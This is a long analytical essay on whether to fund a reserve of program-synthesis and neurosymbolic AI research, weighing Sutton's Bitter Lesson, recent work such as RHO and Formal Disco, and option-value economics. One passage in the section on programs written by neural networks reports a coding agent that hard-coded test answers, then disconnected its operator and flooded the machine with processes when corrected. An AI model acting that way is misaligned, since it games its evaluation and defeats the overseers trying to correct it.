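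Their definition of neurosymbolic AI is broad enough to weaken the argument for a subsidy. It includes AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's systems for proving theorems, and language models that run code to check a calculation. Large companies paid for all of these, so the market isn't neglecting neurosymbolic AI as they define it. A claim of neglect has to be about something narrower, such as systems that learn libraries of readable programs without a large language model.

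A funder who accepts the case still has to decide whom to pay. Klinger and colleagues warn that officials find it hard to judge work outside the mainstream, and that researchers, who know much more about its quality, can exploit this to win grants. Officials also have their own reasons to back whatever looks strongest today, especially if they believe their country is in a race. Public budgets are also small compared with those of technology companies, but this matters less for a reserve than for an attempt to redirect the whole field, because a reserve only has to keep one research community going.

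Jensen and colleagues favour dedicated research institutes for approaches that draw on several disciplines, such as neuromorphic and quantum AI. An institute keeps enough specialists together long enough for collaborations to become established, and it attracts students. The same reasoning could apply to program synthesis, which needs people who understand programming languages, logic and machine learning. An institute would also address Kortum's worry about critical mass better than scattered grants would. But it would commit much of the money to one group's judgement about which version of program-based AI will matter.

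## The case for letting it lapse or leaving it to neural AI

Opponents of a separate reserve could argue that nobody would use it, because hand-designed structure keeps losing to general methods that exploit more computing power, and that the people it employs could have been making neural networks safer. Or they could argue that nobody needs to fund it, because the neural AI industry already pays to maintain the useful parts of program synthesis. It is hard to hold both views, since the first implies that explicit programs are a losing approach and the second depends on their success. The research behind these arguments wasn't about a reserve, so applying it here is again an inference.

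### Sutton's Bitter Lesson

The best-known argument that hand-designed structure loses to general methods is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner known for his work on reinforcement learning, concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation had proved the most effective, "by a large margin". He attributed this to the falling price of computation. Building in expert knowledge works best for a researcher with a fixed computer and a short project, but over a slightly longer period far more computation becomes available, and a general method that can use it overtakes the expert's design. In chess, for example, many researchers tried to encode how strong players think, but the machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search.

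Sutton called the recurring mistake "building in how we think we think". A domain-specific language can repeat this mistake, because its designer decides in advance which operations matter. If the reserve preserves such languages, a general method may already be able to outperform them by the time a trigger occurs.

Sutton still holds this view. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, which first appeared in Nature in November 2025, quotes him as saying that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". Most of his colleagues seem to disagree. When the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed its members in 2025, the vast majority of respondents said neural networks alone would not reach human-level intelligence, and most thought a lot of symbolic AI would be needed. But the survey measured opinion,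 and it came before the 2026 results described below.

The feature also describes Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to write down common sense as logical rules, which now has more than 25 million rules. Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at MIT who uses symbolic methods when they help, told the magazine that turning common sense into mathematics was "almost surely a bad idea". People can accept Sutton's warning about projects like Cyc without applying it to every system that uses symbols.

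### Whether the lesson applies to program search

Sutton recommends two general methods, search and learning. A program synthesizer searches, and DreamCoder also learns. Sutton advised researchers to build in only "meta-methods" that can find the world's complexity for themselves. DreamCoder's cycle of solving, compressing and training fits that description fairly well, since its developers did not tell it how to sort a list, for example. On this reading, Sutton's argument counts against hand-written rules and hand-designed languages, but not against searching for programs as such. His 2025 phrase "more manually crafted" supports this reading.

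Blind program search can use extra computation, but it gains little from it. With 20 building blocks, each extra step in a program makes the search 20 times larger. A thousand times more computation therefore extends the longest program it can reach by only log(1000)/log(20), or about 2.3 steps.

Learning lets the search reach longer solutions with the same added computation. In the earlier example, a library of 25 blocks shortened a solution from ten steps to four, so each call did the work of 2.5 original steps. With that library, a thousandfold increase in computation extends the search by 2.1 calls, equivalent to 5.4 original steps. That is more than twice the gain without learning, but the computation required still grows exponentially with solution length unless the system keeps finding better blocks.

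Sutton's argument therefore counts most against pure search, which relies most on an expert to narrow the search space and is also the version best suited to a crisis. It counts less against neural-guided search with a learned library, and very little against programs that a language model writes, because the model itself improves with computation.

Sutton's explanation also assumes that computation keeps getting cheaper. If scaling stalled because prices stopped falling, expert knowledge would regain some of its advantage. If prices kept falling but larger networks stopped performing better, his advice would be to look for another general method, and program search would be one candidate among others.

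### Low odds of use and the cost in talent

If Sutton is right and program-based AI will probably never lead the field, people are less likely to use it as a fallback, but the value of the fallback also depends on how much it would help if they did. Suppose, using invented figures, that maintaining it costs $20 million a year, with a 2% chance each year that people will need it and find that it works. If the head start would then be worth $5 billion, the expected benefit is $100 million a year, five times the cost. If it would be worth only $500 million, the expected benefit is $10 million a year, and the funder should stop. Two people can therefore agree on the 2% and disagree about the funding.

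The odds still matter, because at 0.02% a year even the $5 billion head start would justify spending only $1 million a year. Opponents who rely on Sutton therefore need to argue that the method is extremely unlikely to work after a trigger, which is a much stronger claim than saying neural networks will probably stay ahead.

The loss of talent is harder to dismiss than the expense, because a funder can raise a budget faster than it can train experts. Someone who works on program search for ten years could have used that time to make neural networks safer, and neural networks are the systems people use. The objection is stronger if no known alternative to neural networks would be safer.

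How much is lost depends on what these people would do instead. A specialist in logic and programming languages may contribute little to training neural networks but a great deal to checking the code those networks write. Companies are already hiring for this work. Latent Space's *The War Against Slop and an Emerging Weapon to Fight it* lists four that sell AI systems for proving software correct: Harmonic, Theorem, Axiom Math and &Truth. Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor who co-created the widely used logic solver cvc5, co-founded &Truth.

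A reserve would have to compete with such firms for staff, which would raise its cost. The firms also keep some of the relevant skills in use without any subsidy, which is the basis of the other case against the reserve.

### Language models that already use symbols

Gary Marcus, one of the best-known advocates of neurosymbolic AI, argues that it is already winning. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he accuses leading figures in machine learning of trying to suppress the idea for decades and says they have now vindicated it by accident. OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 are language models that can run code while working on a problem. The network determines what to calculate, and an ordinary programming language, which is a symbolic system, does the calculation.

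In July 2026, someone asked Marcus why he considered it a failure that AI laboratories now use neurosymbolic tools and harnesses, the ordinary software that runs a model's tools and manages its work. He replied that he didn't consider it a failure. He had already written a newsletter about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, titled "The biggest advance in AI since the LLM".

Opponents of a subsidy can cite this as further evidence that companies already pay for much neurosymbolic work. Academic interest is growing too. According to Scientific American, Brandon Colelough of the University of Maryland found that the number of papers on neurosymbolic AI began to rise steeply around 2021.

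### Evolving a program to control a robot

Language models can also search for programs over many generations. Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues (2026), in *RHO*, used this approach to control simulated robot arms. The usual neural method trains one network to turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. RHO instead produces a set of Python files that decide what the robot should do. The search repeats these steps:

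1. The system picks a parent program from a pool.
2. A coding agent, which is a language model that can edit files and run software, receives the program with a record of its successes and failures. It edits the files, tries them on the simulated robot, reads the error messages and revises its work.
3. If the new program earns more reward than its parent on a small batch of tasks, the system tests it more widely and adds it to the pool.
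4. The pool keeps any program that is the best on some task, even if its average is poor, and drops those that others have made redundant.

At the end, the system deploys the program with the highest average score. In the two main tests, this program ran without further help from a language model. Elmaaroufi and colleagues compared it with published results for two neural controllers, OpenVLA and π0.5, and for CaP-Agent0, an agent that writes code during the task and may call a language model up to 66 times per trial.

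| Simulated test | RHO | CaP-Agent0 with repeated corrections | CaP-Agent0 with one attempt | Neural controllers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robosuite, 700 trials | 70.0% | 68.3% | 24.0% | Not compared |
| LIBERO-PRO, 3,000 trials | 45.0% | 18.2% | Not compared | π0.5: 12.8%; OpenVLA: 0.0% |

LIBERO-PRO tests whether a controller has learned more than the original scenes by moving the objects or changing the instructions. RHO's program did much better on it than the neural controllers, but failed more than half the time. RHO's small lead on Robosuite came from one task, passing an object between two arms, where it succeeded in 86 of 100 trials, compared with 20 for CaP-Agent0. It was worse than CaP-Agent0 at restacking cubes and lifting with two arms, and both systems almost always failed to fit a nut.

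These results also bear on Sutton's argument. One session with a coding agent cost $3.19 and produced a program that scored 30.0% on Robosuite. The full search ran the same model for 200 generations, cost $2,821 and reached 70.0%. Extra computation improved the programs, but at almost 900 times the cost.

Imposing more structure lowered the score, as Sutton would probably have predicted. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 35.0% when it could organise the code freely, but only 18.1% when Elmaaroufi and colleagues required it to write each controller as a finite state machine (a fixed set of modes with rules for moving between them).

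The best program contains checks that an engineer could read and reuse. It rejects objects of implausible size, confirms that the arm can reach a position before trying to grip, and switches to another camera when object detection is uncertain. But it calls neural networks to find objects and choose grips, so only the control logic is explicit. All the tests were in simulation, and Elmaaroufi and colleagues expect that a real robot would require adapting the vision components and retuning some constants.

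### Proving that programs are correct

RHO tests programs by running them, which can miss rare failures. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets a specification for every input the specification covers. Writing the proofs used to take experts years, but language models now do much of that work. Kleppmann (2025) explained in *Prediction* that the models' unreliability matters less here than elsewhere because a small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and makes the model try again.

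Language models had few examples to learn from. The largest public collection of human-written programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, had fewer than 800 files. In *Formal Disco*, Poesia, Henniger and colleagues (2026) used language models to generate more than 100,000 verified programs in Dafny and two similar systems, Verus and Frama-C. An "initiator" model read a description of a random open-source project and sketched a related program with its specification and proof. A "fixer" repaired programs the verifier rejected, and an "extender" added features to those that passed.

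A model rewarded only for passing the verifier could simply write easy programs. To prevent this, Poesia and colleagues measured how varied the collection was. If P(v) is the share of programs with some property v, such as a particular arrangement of loops, then the variety, or entropy, is:

H = −Σ P(v) log P(v)

Entropy is highest when the programs are spread evenly over many values of v. Each program contributes −log P(v), so programs with rarer values contribute more. With logarithms to base 2, a program that shares its loop arrangement with half the collection scores 1, while one whose arrangement appears once in 1,024 programs scores 10. The researchers ranked successful programs on four such properties and trained the next version of the model only on the most unusual third.

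They started with Claude models, which succeeded in only 11% of attempts to start a program in Verus and 23% in Dafny. They trained Qwen 2.5-Coder, a freely available model with 32 billion weights, on the results. After five rounds, it equalled or beat the original Claude models at all three jobs. In a separate test, it had to add the logical hints the verifier needs to human-written Verus programs. Training on the new collection raised its success rate from 8.7% to 43.0%, matching Claude Opus 4.5. In Dafny, it needed 16 attempts per program to reach 40.4%, about what Opus managed in one.

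Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a larger project, in which Claude and engineers from the company Theorem proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries already in use. For comparison, experts had needed 20 person-years to verify a single operating system kernel, seL4. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs and checking for crashes. Claude turned such tests into proofs and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

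EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 places where a test feeds data into a library. They show that the compiled program will exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, for any input under 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. The guarantee holds within a mathematical model of one type of processor, RISC-V, running Linux.

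*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the length of the result in its title, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts it at a billion lines. Either is far more than people could write or read. In mathematics, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, largely on its own, while mathematicians were partway through a multi-year effort to do the same.

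This work also keeps older symbolic tools in use. Dafny, Verus and Frama-C pass their logical problems to solvers such as Z3, which Fitzgerald's pure-search synthesizer also used. Barrett told Latent Space that Amazon's systems call another solver, cvc5, billions of times a day. Poesia and colleagues modelled Formal Disco's shared list of tasks on AM and Eurisko, discovery programs from the 1970s and 1980s that used hand-written rules where Formal Disco uses language models. So an opponent of the reserve can fairly say that neural AI has given parts of this tradition more users and more money than a small research fund could.

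### Programs written by neural networks and AI that is a program

A proof that a software library can't crash is valuable, but the library isn't an AI system, and the proof doesn't explain how Claude reasons. A bank that used a neural network to decide on loans could verify all the software around the network and still be unable to explain why the network had rejected an applicant. A program-based AI would make that decision with rules the bank could read.

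RHO comes closer to program-based AI because its finished program chooses the robot's actions. Much of what the system has learned about handling objects is in the code, where an engineer can change it. But RHO still needs a language model to learn new tasks, and the finished program needs vision networks to run, so a ban on neural networks could stop both the learning and the program.

A funder who wants protection against misbehaving neural networks also can't rely entirely on those networks to build the alternative, because they may misbehave while building it. In an early run, Elmaaroufi and colleagues told a coding agent to stop writing fixed answers to individual test cases. The agent instead disconnected the operator from the computer and overloaded the machine by launching endless copies of a process. The researchers concluded that verbal correction was not enough to contain such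 an agent and isolated it from the scoring system.

Formal verification also solves a different problem from much of program synthesis. It starts with a specification, whereas FlashFill and DreamCoder infer a rule from examples, and easier proofs don't supply that rule. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes deciding what to prove and how to model the system. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells help with such decisions, but their argument holds regardless, because a proof shows only that a program meets its specification. If the specification contains the wrong customer discount, for example, the proof won't reveal the mistake.

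The work on Formal Disco suggests one way to reduce dependence on large commercial models. Poesia and colleagues transferred a specialised skill from Claude to a much smaller model that anyone can download and keep. A reserve could store such models as well as the programs they produce. This would help if a company closed its service or raised its prices, but not if a government banned models of that size.

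Neural AI therefore makes the reserve cheaper to maintain but doesn't replace all of it. A fund could leave solvers, proof checkers and coding agents to companies, and pay for pure search, library learning with small networks, and training people to design the languages and searches. It could also use the industry's output. For instance, library learning might use Formal Disco's verified programs, since fragments that recur across 100,000 working programs are natural candidates for new building blocks.

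## How to work out what the reserve is worth

The narrower fund, for pure search, library learning with small networks, and training, could be worth its cost in two ways. It has *insurance value* if it would help people after a trigger. It has *quasi-option value* if keeping the research alive lets a funder learn more before making a choice that is hard to reverse. Economists have at times called both "option value", but a funder has to estimate them differently.

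### A yearly rule for the insurance value

A simple estimate of the insurance value multiplies four numbers:

expected benefit per year = p × a × h × b

Here p is the chance of a trigger in any one year, and a is the chance that program-based AI then proves adequate and people choose it. h is the head start in years, and b is the yearly benefit of using the fallback. The reserve is worth funding if the result exceeds its yearly cost.

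The following figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured any of them. With a 2% chance of a trigger, a 10% chance that the fallback is adequate and chosen, a head start of four years and a benefit of $10 billion a year, the reserve is worth:

2% × 10% × 4 × $10 billion = $80 million a year

With the other three inputs fixed, each year of head start adds $20 million to the reserve's yearly value, so a $50 million budget is justified only if the head start is at least two and a half years. If the head start is only six months, the reserve is worth $10 million a year, which is too little to justify that budget.

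The benefit b is only what program-based AI would add beyond what the next best alternative would provide. If scaling stalled, existing neural networks would still work, so b might be small. After a ban, the alternative might be ordinary software and more staff, and b could be much larger.

The head start also has value only while people want the fallback. Suppose governments withdraw large neural networks for three years, and the fallback takes two years to deploy with the reserve and six without it. The head start is four years, but users gain only one year of use because the networks return at the end of the third year.

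Finally, b includes benefits to everyone. A company that expected to capture a tenth of those benefits would value the reserve at $8 million a year and would not pay $50 million for it. Acemoglu modelled this incentive problem.

### Which inputs each side disputes

| Input | Reason to expect a higher figure | Reason to expect a lower figure |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a trigger | AI has changed its dominant approach several times since 1956 | Past changes give no date for the next one, and neural networks are still improving |
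| Chance that the fallback is adequate and chosen | Learned libraries let a search reach longer programs | General methods keep overtaking hand-designed ones, and other alternatives would compete |
| Head start | Tacit knowledge disappears when practitioners leave | Companies maintain many of the tools, and language models could help to rebuild the rest |
| Benefit per year | Hospitals or power companies might lose systems they rely on | Older networks, ordinary software and people could do much of the work |

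The two arguments against the reserve concern different inputs. Someone who follows Sutton thinks a is very low. Someone who thinks neural AI already maintains the useful parts of program synthesis can accept a higher value for a, but expects h to be short because so much would survive without the fund.

Moderate disagreements about each input multiply into a large disagreement about the total. An optimist might choose 5%, 20%, five years and $20 billion, which gives $1 billion a year. A sceptic might choose 1%, 2%, six months and $5 billion, which gives $500,000. Their inputs differ by factors of four to ten, but their answers differ by a factor of 2,000. A funder can't work out who is right from the multiplication alone. But because the inputs are multiplied, halving the uncertainty about the head start helps as much as halving the uncertainty about the odds of a trigger, and the head start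 may be easier to study.

### What the rule leaves out

The inputs probably aren't independent, though the rule treats them as if they were. For example, a crisis might lead to a transparency requirement, so a funder who gives each a 1% chance and adds them may count one event twice.

Multiplying averages can also mislead. Suppose the 2% consists of a 1% chance of a mild trigger and a 1% chance of a severe one. In the mild case, the fallback has an 18% chance of being adequate and chosen, and its benefit is $2 billion a year. In the severe case, the chance is 2% and the benefit is $18 billion a year. The averages are still 10% and $10 billion, and multiplying them gives $80 million for a four-year head start, but the correct value is $29 million. If the 18% and 2% chances were swapped, it would be $131 million. A funder should therefore do a separate calculation for each trigger and each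 version of program-based AI, and add the results only where the events don't overlap.

The rule also compares an active reserve with a field that has vanished. In practice, knowledge fades slowly after funding stops, and a funder who stops keeps some of the benefit free of charge. Let V be the yearly value from the rule, c the yearly cost, d the rate at which the head start fades each year, and r the rate at which the funder discounts the future. If nothing else changes, funding the reserve forever is worth (V − c)/r, while stopping now is worth V/(r + d). Continuing is better only if:

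c < V × d/(r + d)

With V at $80 million and r at 5%, the spending limit is $53 million if the head start fades at 10% a year, so the $50 million reserve only just passes. At 5% a year, the limit falls to $40 million and the reserve fails, even though it passed the simpler test. At 30%, the limit rises to $69 million. So the case for continuous funding is strongest where people forget quickly.

The rule also omits the value of ideas that people can use now. If a $50 million programme yields $15 million a year in such benefits, its value as insurance has to cover only the remaining $35 million.

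People also buy insurance because they dislike risk, so they will pay more for it than the loss they expect. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes this extra amount as the older meaning of "option value" in environmental economics, which is the difference between what people would pay in advance to keep something available and the benefit they expect from it. For a reserve, the adjustment for risk aversion is probably small. Under a common assumption, an extra dollar is worth twice as much to someone with half the income. A crisis that cut everyone's income by 10% would then make the fallback's help about 11% more valuable, which is a small change compared with the uncertainty in the other inputs.

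### Real budgets for related research

The $50 million in the example is large for public research in this area. In 2020, the US National Science Foundation awarded $10 million to "Understanding the World Through Code", a project led by Solar-Lezama at MIT with five other universities. The project aimed to learn scientific models as code, similar to what scientists write by hand, in fields such as organic chemistry and cognitive science. Awards of this type ran for five years, so an active program synthesis collaboration cost about $2 million a year.

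Expeditions in Computing, the programme that made the award, now offers more money over a longer period. NSF's *Expeditions in Computing (Expeditions)* (2026) sets a maximum of $15 million over seven years, or about $2.1 million a year. NSF's ordinary computing grants range from awards for single researchers to team awards of about $1 million a year.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has spent more on neurosymbolic systems. Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025) puts the budget of DARPA's Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) programme at $9.6 million in 2023, $14 million in 2024, $19 million in 2025 and $4 million in 2026. The report attributes the fall in 2026 to an administrative reorganisation and, probably, to the programme nearing its end.

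A newer DARPA programme, CLARA, also combines learning with reasoning. Grosof's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (2026) describes it as exploratory work on foundations for high-assurance AI. It is cheap per team, as SamSearch's 2026 notice of the same title limits each award to $2 million across both phases.

In Britain, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds Safeguarded AI, a programme on mathematical modelling and formal verification. Longterm Wiki, quoting ARIA's website, puts the programme's funding at £59 million. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that it began in mid-2024 and will finish at the end of 2027. That averages roughly £17 million a year.

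These budgets indicate what it costs to keep a research community of a given size at work, though none of them is a price for pure search. ANSR combines symbols with neural networks, and ARIA is building tools for AI agents to use. A $50 million reserve would cost more than two and a half times as much as ANSR in its most expensive year, or about as much as 25 groups like Solar-Lezama's.

### Levels of readiness

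A funder can also buy much less than a full research programme. The table compares five levels of readiness. The last column shows how much time each level must save to cover its cost, if a one-year head start is worth $20 million a year, as in the illustrative example.

| Level | What it preserves | Yearly cost | Head start needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archived code | Papers, programs and data | $50,000 (assumed) | 1 day |
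| Maintained tools and benchmarks | Software that runs on current machines, with tests for it | $500,000 (assumed) | 9 days |
| A few trained people | Tacit knowledge | $1 million (a large ordinary NSF grant) | 18 days |
| An active group | New results and new students | $2 million (the 2020 NSF award) | 5 weeks |
| A near-competitive system | Something organisations could adopt quickly | $500 million (assumed) | 25 years |

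On these assumptions, the cheaper levels look well worth their cost. Even if a trigger were a tenth as likely, an active group would pay for itself by saving a year.

If the near-competitive system has only a 10% chance of being adequate and chosen, it would have to save 25 years to justify its cost, which is far too many. Its chance is presumably higher. At 50%, a year of head start is worth $100 million, and the system needs to save five years. That is still a lot, and if a system came that close to competing with neural networks, companies might well pay for it themselves.

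Each level should be compared with the one below it, because much of the saving may come from the cheapest steps. Moving from maintained tools to an active group costs another $1.5 million a year and has to save another four weeks to justify the expense. If Kortum is right about critical mass, a few isolated specialists may add little to an archive, and the worthwhile step is to a full group.

An estimate of a new fund's value should also include only what the fund adds to existing grants. If DARPA and NSF would support similar people anyway, the fund provides only part of the head start. But their support isn't designed for continuity. ANSR's budget fell by almost 80% in a year, and NSF requires past Expeditions recipients who apply again to propose "substantially new research topics". Requiring new topics makes sense for a programme that seeks discoveries, but a reserve may need the same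 group to keep the same skills for decades.

### The value of learning before deciding

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, introduced the idea behind quasi-option value in 1974. The OECD explains it with a forest that a government could clear for farmland. The value of the crops is known, but the forest might contain valuable genetic information. If the government clears the forest now, it can't reverse the decision. If it waits until it learns what the forest contains, it can preserve the forest if it proves valuable and clear it otherwise. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares clearing now with preserving forever, so it leaves out the value of being able to decide later.

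For program-based AI, letting the research lapse is the choice that is hard to reverse. Another illustrative example covers two five-year periods and assumes that nobody can restart the research once it lapses. The reserve costs $250 million in each period and provides $100 million of insurance value in the first. By the end of the first period, the funder learns how promising the fallback is. There is a 20% chance that the reserve will be worth $1.5 billion in the second period and an 80% chance that it will be worth only $50 million.

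| Plan | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let it lapse now | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Fund both periods regardless | −$150 million | +$90 million | −$60 million |
| Fund the first, then continue only if the news is good | −$150 million | +$250 million | +$100 million |

A funder who considers only the first two plans will let the research lapse. The third plan is better because it avoids a $200 million loss in the 80% of cases where the news is bad.

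Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, distinguishes two ways to measure this advantage. Quasi-option value is the gain from learning, given that the funder keeps the research alive for now. Here it is $160 million, the difference between +$100 million with learning and −$60 million without it. *Real option value*, the measure used in finance, is how much more the funder's best plan is worth when it can wait and learn than when it must make a final choice now. Here it is $100 million, because without the chance to learn, the funder would let the research lapse and get zero.

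The $100 million total already includes the gain from learning, so neither figure should be added to it. As the OECD explains, quasi-option value measures the improvement from using a better decision procedure, and someone who already uses that procedure doesn't need to calculate it.

The gain disappears if the funder would learn nothing in five more years. The funder will learn some things without paying for a reserve, such as whether neural networks have stopped improving. But someone has to do the research to find out others, such as whether library learning works on larger problems. A reserve whose researchers never test their methods on harder problems may preserve skills, but it produces little of this second kind of information.

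The gain also depends on how hard it would be to restart the research. The OECD points out that a cleared forest may partly grow back, and a research field can recover too. The funder would do better to let the research lapse now if the good news would arrive anyway and the field could then be revived for less than $750 million, including the cost of the delay.

Money spent on research can't be recovered either, so the same reasoning supports delaying the most expensive levels of readiness. It favours keeping a small group at work while evidence accumulates, and building a near-competitive system only if the evidence is good.

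The OECD describes one attempt to measure the quasi-option value of forests in Costa Rica. The quasi-option value justified more conservation, but it mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how much the forests benefit the rest of the world. If research reserves are similar, a funder will learn more by improving its estimates of the head start and the chance of success than by refining the option calculation.

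### Adner and Levinthal's objection

Companies have used options to plan research for decades. *Valuation of R and D Projects Using Options Pricing and Decision Analysis* describes a trial on 13 early-stage projects at Westinghouse's research centre. The centre later applied the method to all its projects. In *Real Options Reasoning and a New Look at the R&D Investment Strategies*, McGrath and Nerkar (2004) studied US drug industry patents from 1979 to 1995 and found that firms' choices of new research areas were consistent with options reasoning. They also argue that when a firm stops investing in an area, it stops learning and forgets its routines, so the option in effect expires. This supports continuous funding, though a drug company's patents give it a claim on future profits that a public reserve wouldn't have.

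Adner and Levinthal, in *What Is Not a Real Option*, object that research often lacks the feature that makes options valuable. An option limits losses only if its holder gives up when the news is bad. A financial option has a market price and an expiry date to guide that decision. Research has neither, and researchers can change their goals instead of giving up.

They call the resulting problem the "impossibility of proving failure". A team that misses a target has shown only that it couldn't reach it with the time and money available. It might succeed with more of both, or with a different approach or application. A program synthesis group that did badly on puzzles could turn to robotics, and then to scientific modelling. Each move could be reasonable, and the funder might never reach a point where stopping seemed justified. Because options with more time left are worth more, an optimist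 could even use the lack of a deadline to justify a higher valuation.

The people involved also have different incentives. Adner and Levinthal distinguish between executives, who hold many options, and project managers, whose own project is the option and whose careers may depend on it. Managers at one technology company told them about a "death row" of projects that the company had formally decided to end but that kept getting reprieves.

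In the two-period example, the plan to stop after bad news was worth $100 million, while funding both periods regardless lost $60 million. If s is the chance that the funder stops when it should, the expected value in millions of dollars is −60 + 160s, which is positive only if s is above 37.5%. A funder who expects to give in to pleas for more time in more than 62.5% of such cases should not start.

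A reserve is also hard to value because a long period without a trigger is weak evidence about whether one will come. If the yearly chance is 2%, there is a 67% chance of seeing none in 20 years. Suppose a funder initially thinks yearly chances of 2% and 0.2% are equally plausible. After 20 years without a trigger, it should still give the higher figure a 41% probability, so learning which is right from experience alone could take generations.

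### Stopping rules that would answer the objection

Adner and Levinthal's remedy is to fix milestones, deadlines and a narrow purpose in advance. For a reserve, the milestones should concern the two inputs that a funder can test without waiting for a trigger, which are the adequacy of the fallback and the length of the head start. Reasonable rules might be:

1. Stop funding a version of program-based AI if, after five years, it has not reached a set level of performance on realistic tasks that outsiders chose at the start. The tasks should match the trigger, so a version meant for a crisis would have to run without large neural networks.
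2. Every two years, ask capable engineers from outside the field to rebuild the reserve's best system from its archive. If they can do it in six months, the head start is no more than six months. In the illustrative example, that would limit the budget to $10 million a year.
3. End every grant on a fixed date, and require a new case for renewal from people who do not depend on the money.
4. Send promising discoveries outside the reserve's purpose to a different fund, so that they can't be a reason to extend it.

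The rebuilding test needs two versions. The engineers should be free to use the best language models when the test simulates a scaling stall, but not when it simulates a crisis.

NSF's Expeditions awards already have stopping points. Reviewers visit each project in its second and fifth years, and further funding depends on the result. A project can receive up to $3 million in the first two years, $9 million in the next three and $3 million in the last two. Stopping after the second year therefore saves up to $12 million of the $15 million, while stopping after the fifth saves at most $3 million. The earlier review can limit losses much more, though two years may be too short to judge a difficult idea.

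ARIA is one funder that did stop. Its Safeguarded AI programme had planned to pay a team to develop specialised machine learning. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), programme director David Dalrymple explains that AI had advanced faster than he expected, and that he thought many of the necessary capabilities would soon arrive "by default". Shortly before applications closed, when he already expected to choose no team, a colleague suggested ending the selection immediately. He agreed, and ARIA's chief executive approved. Ammann reports that ARIA moved the £18 million intended for this work into formal tools.

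Dalrymple and his colleagues relied on their judgement rather than a rule set in advance, and he said that before that conversation he hadn't thought of departing from the process so late. The money also stayed within the programme, which then broadened its aims. Adner and Levinthal might see that as useful flexibility or as the start of the drift they warn about.

A funder could adopt ARIA's reason for stopping, but only for some of the triggers for using the reserve. If frontier AI can do what a program synthesis group does, the group adds little protection against a scaling stall, but it may still be needed in a crisis, when that AI might be unavailable. The funder could then end the work that duplicates neural AI and keep a smaller group on pure search. If that group failed its tests, the funder could reduce the reserve to maintained tools or an archive, at a small fraction of the cost.

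## Whether program-based AI could take over if neural scaling stalled

If scaling stalled, people could still use the best neural networks already trained, so program-based AI would be worth only what it added to them. If those networks could do 90% of a company's programming work and program search raised that to 92%, the benefit would be the value of the extra two points, however well program search performed by itself. How much it could add depends on why scaling had stopped.

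### Three kinds of stall

Neural scaling could stall because developers run out of money, chips or electricity, even though larger networks would still perform better. Researchers would then want methods that do more with the same computing power. Program search could help, because a finished program usually needs far less computing power to run than a large network. But small neural networks would compete for the same role, and existing language models could write many of the programs.

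In a *plateau*, developers could still build larger networks but would gain little from them. They would have computing power to use elsewhere, so a plateau should favour program search more than a resource limit would. But search also has diminishing returns. Ryan Greenblatt's ARC entry, which had GPT-4o write 2,048 programs for each puzzle, became more accurate as the number of programs grew, but each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying that number by the same factor. Knoop and Chollet estimated that beating the benchmark this way would take more than 100 million programs per puzzle, almost 50,000 times as many. After a plateau, researchers would therefore need a learned library that shortened the solutions, or better guidance for the search, which the existing networks could provide.

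A *gap* would open if networks kept improving at most tasks but still couldn't do one class of them. Program search would help only if it was good at that class, and it needs some way to test each candidate program, such as examples or a specification. It might help if networks couldn't work out exact rules from a few examples, but it could do little if they couldn't judge which research questions are worth asking.

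### How likely a stall looks at the end of 2026

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress with a *time horizon*, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models now reach up to 27 hours.

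In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* had already put growth at about tenfold a year but expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027 because of limits on scaling reinforcement learning. A developer can multiply this training by ten fairly cheaply while it takes up a small part of the computing budget, but once it takes up a large part, it can grow only as fast as the whole budget. The November results show no slowdown yet, but the forecast covers another year.

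According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is evidence against an early plateau, but outsiders can't check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

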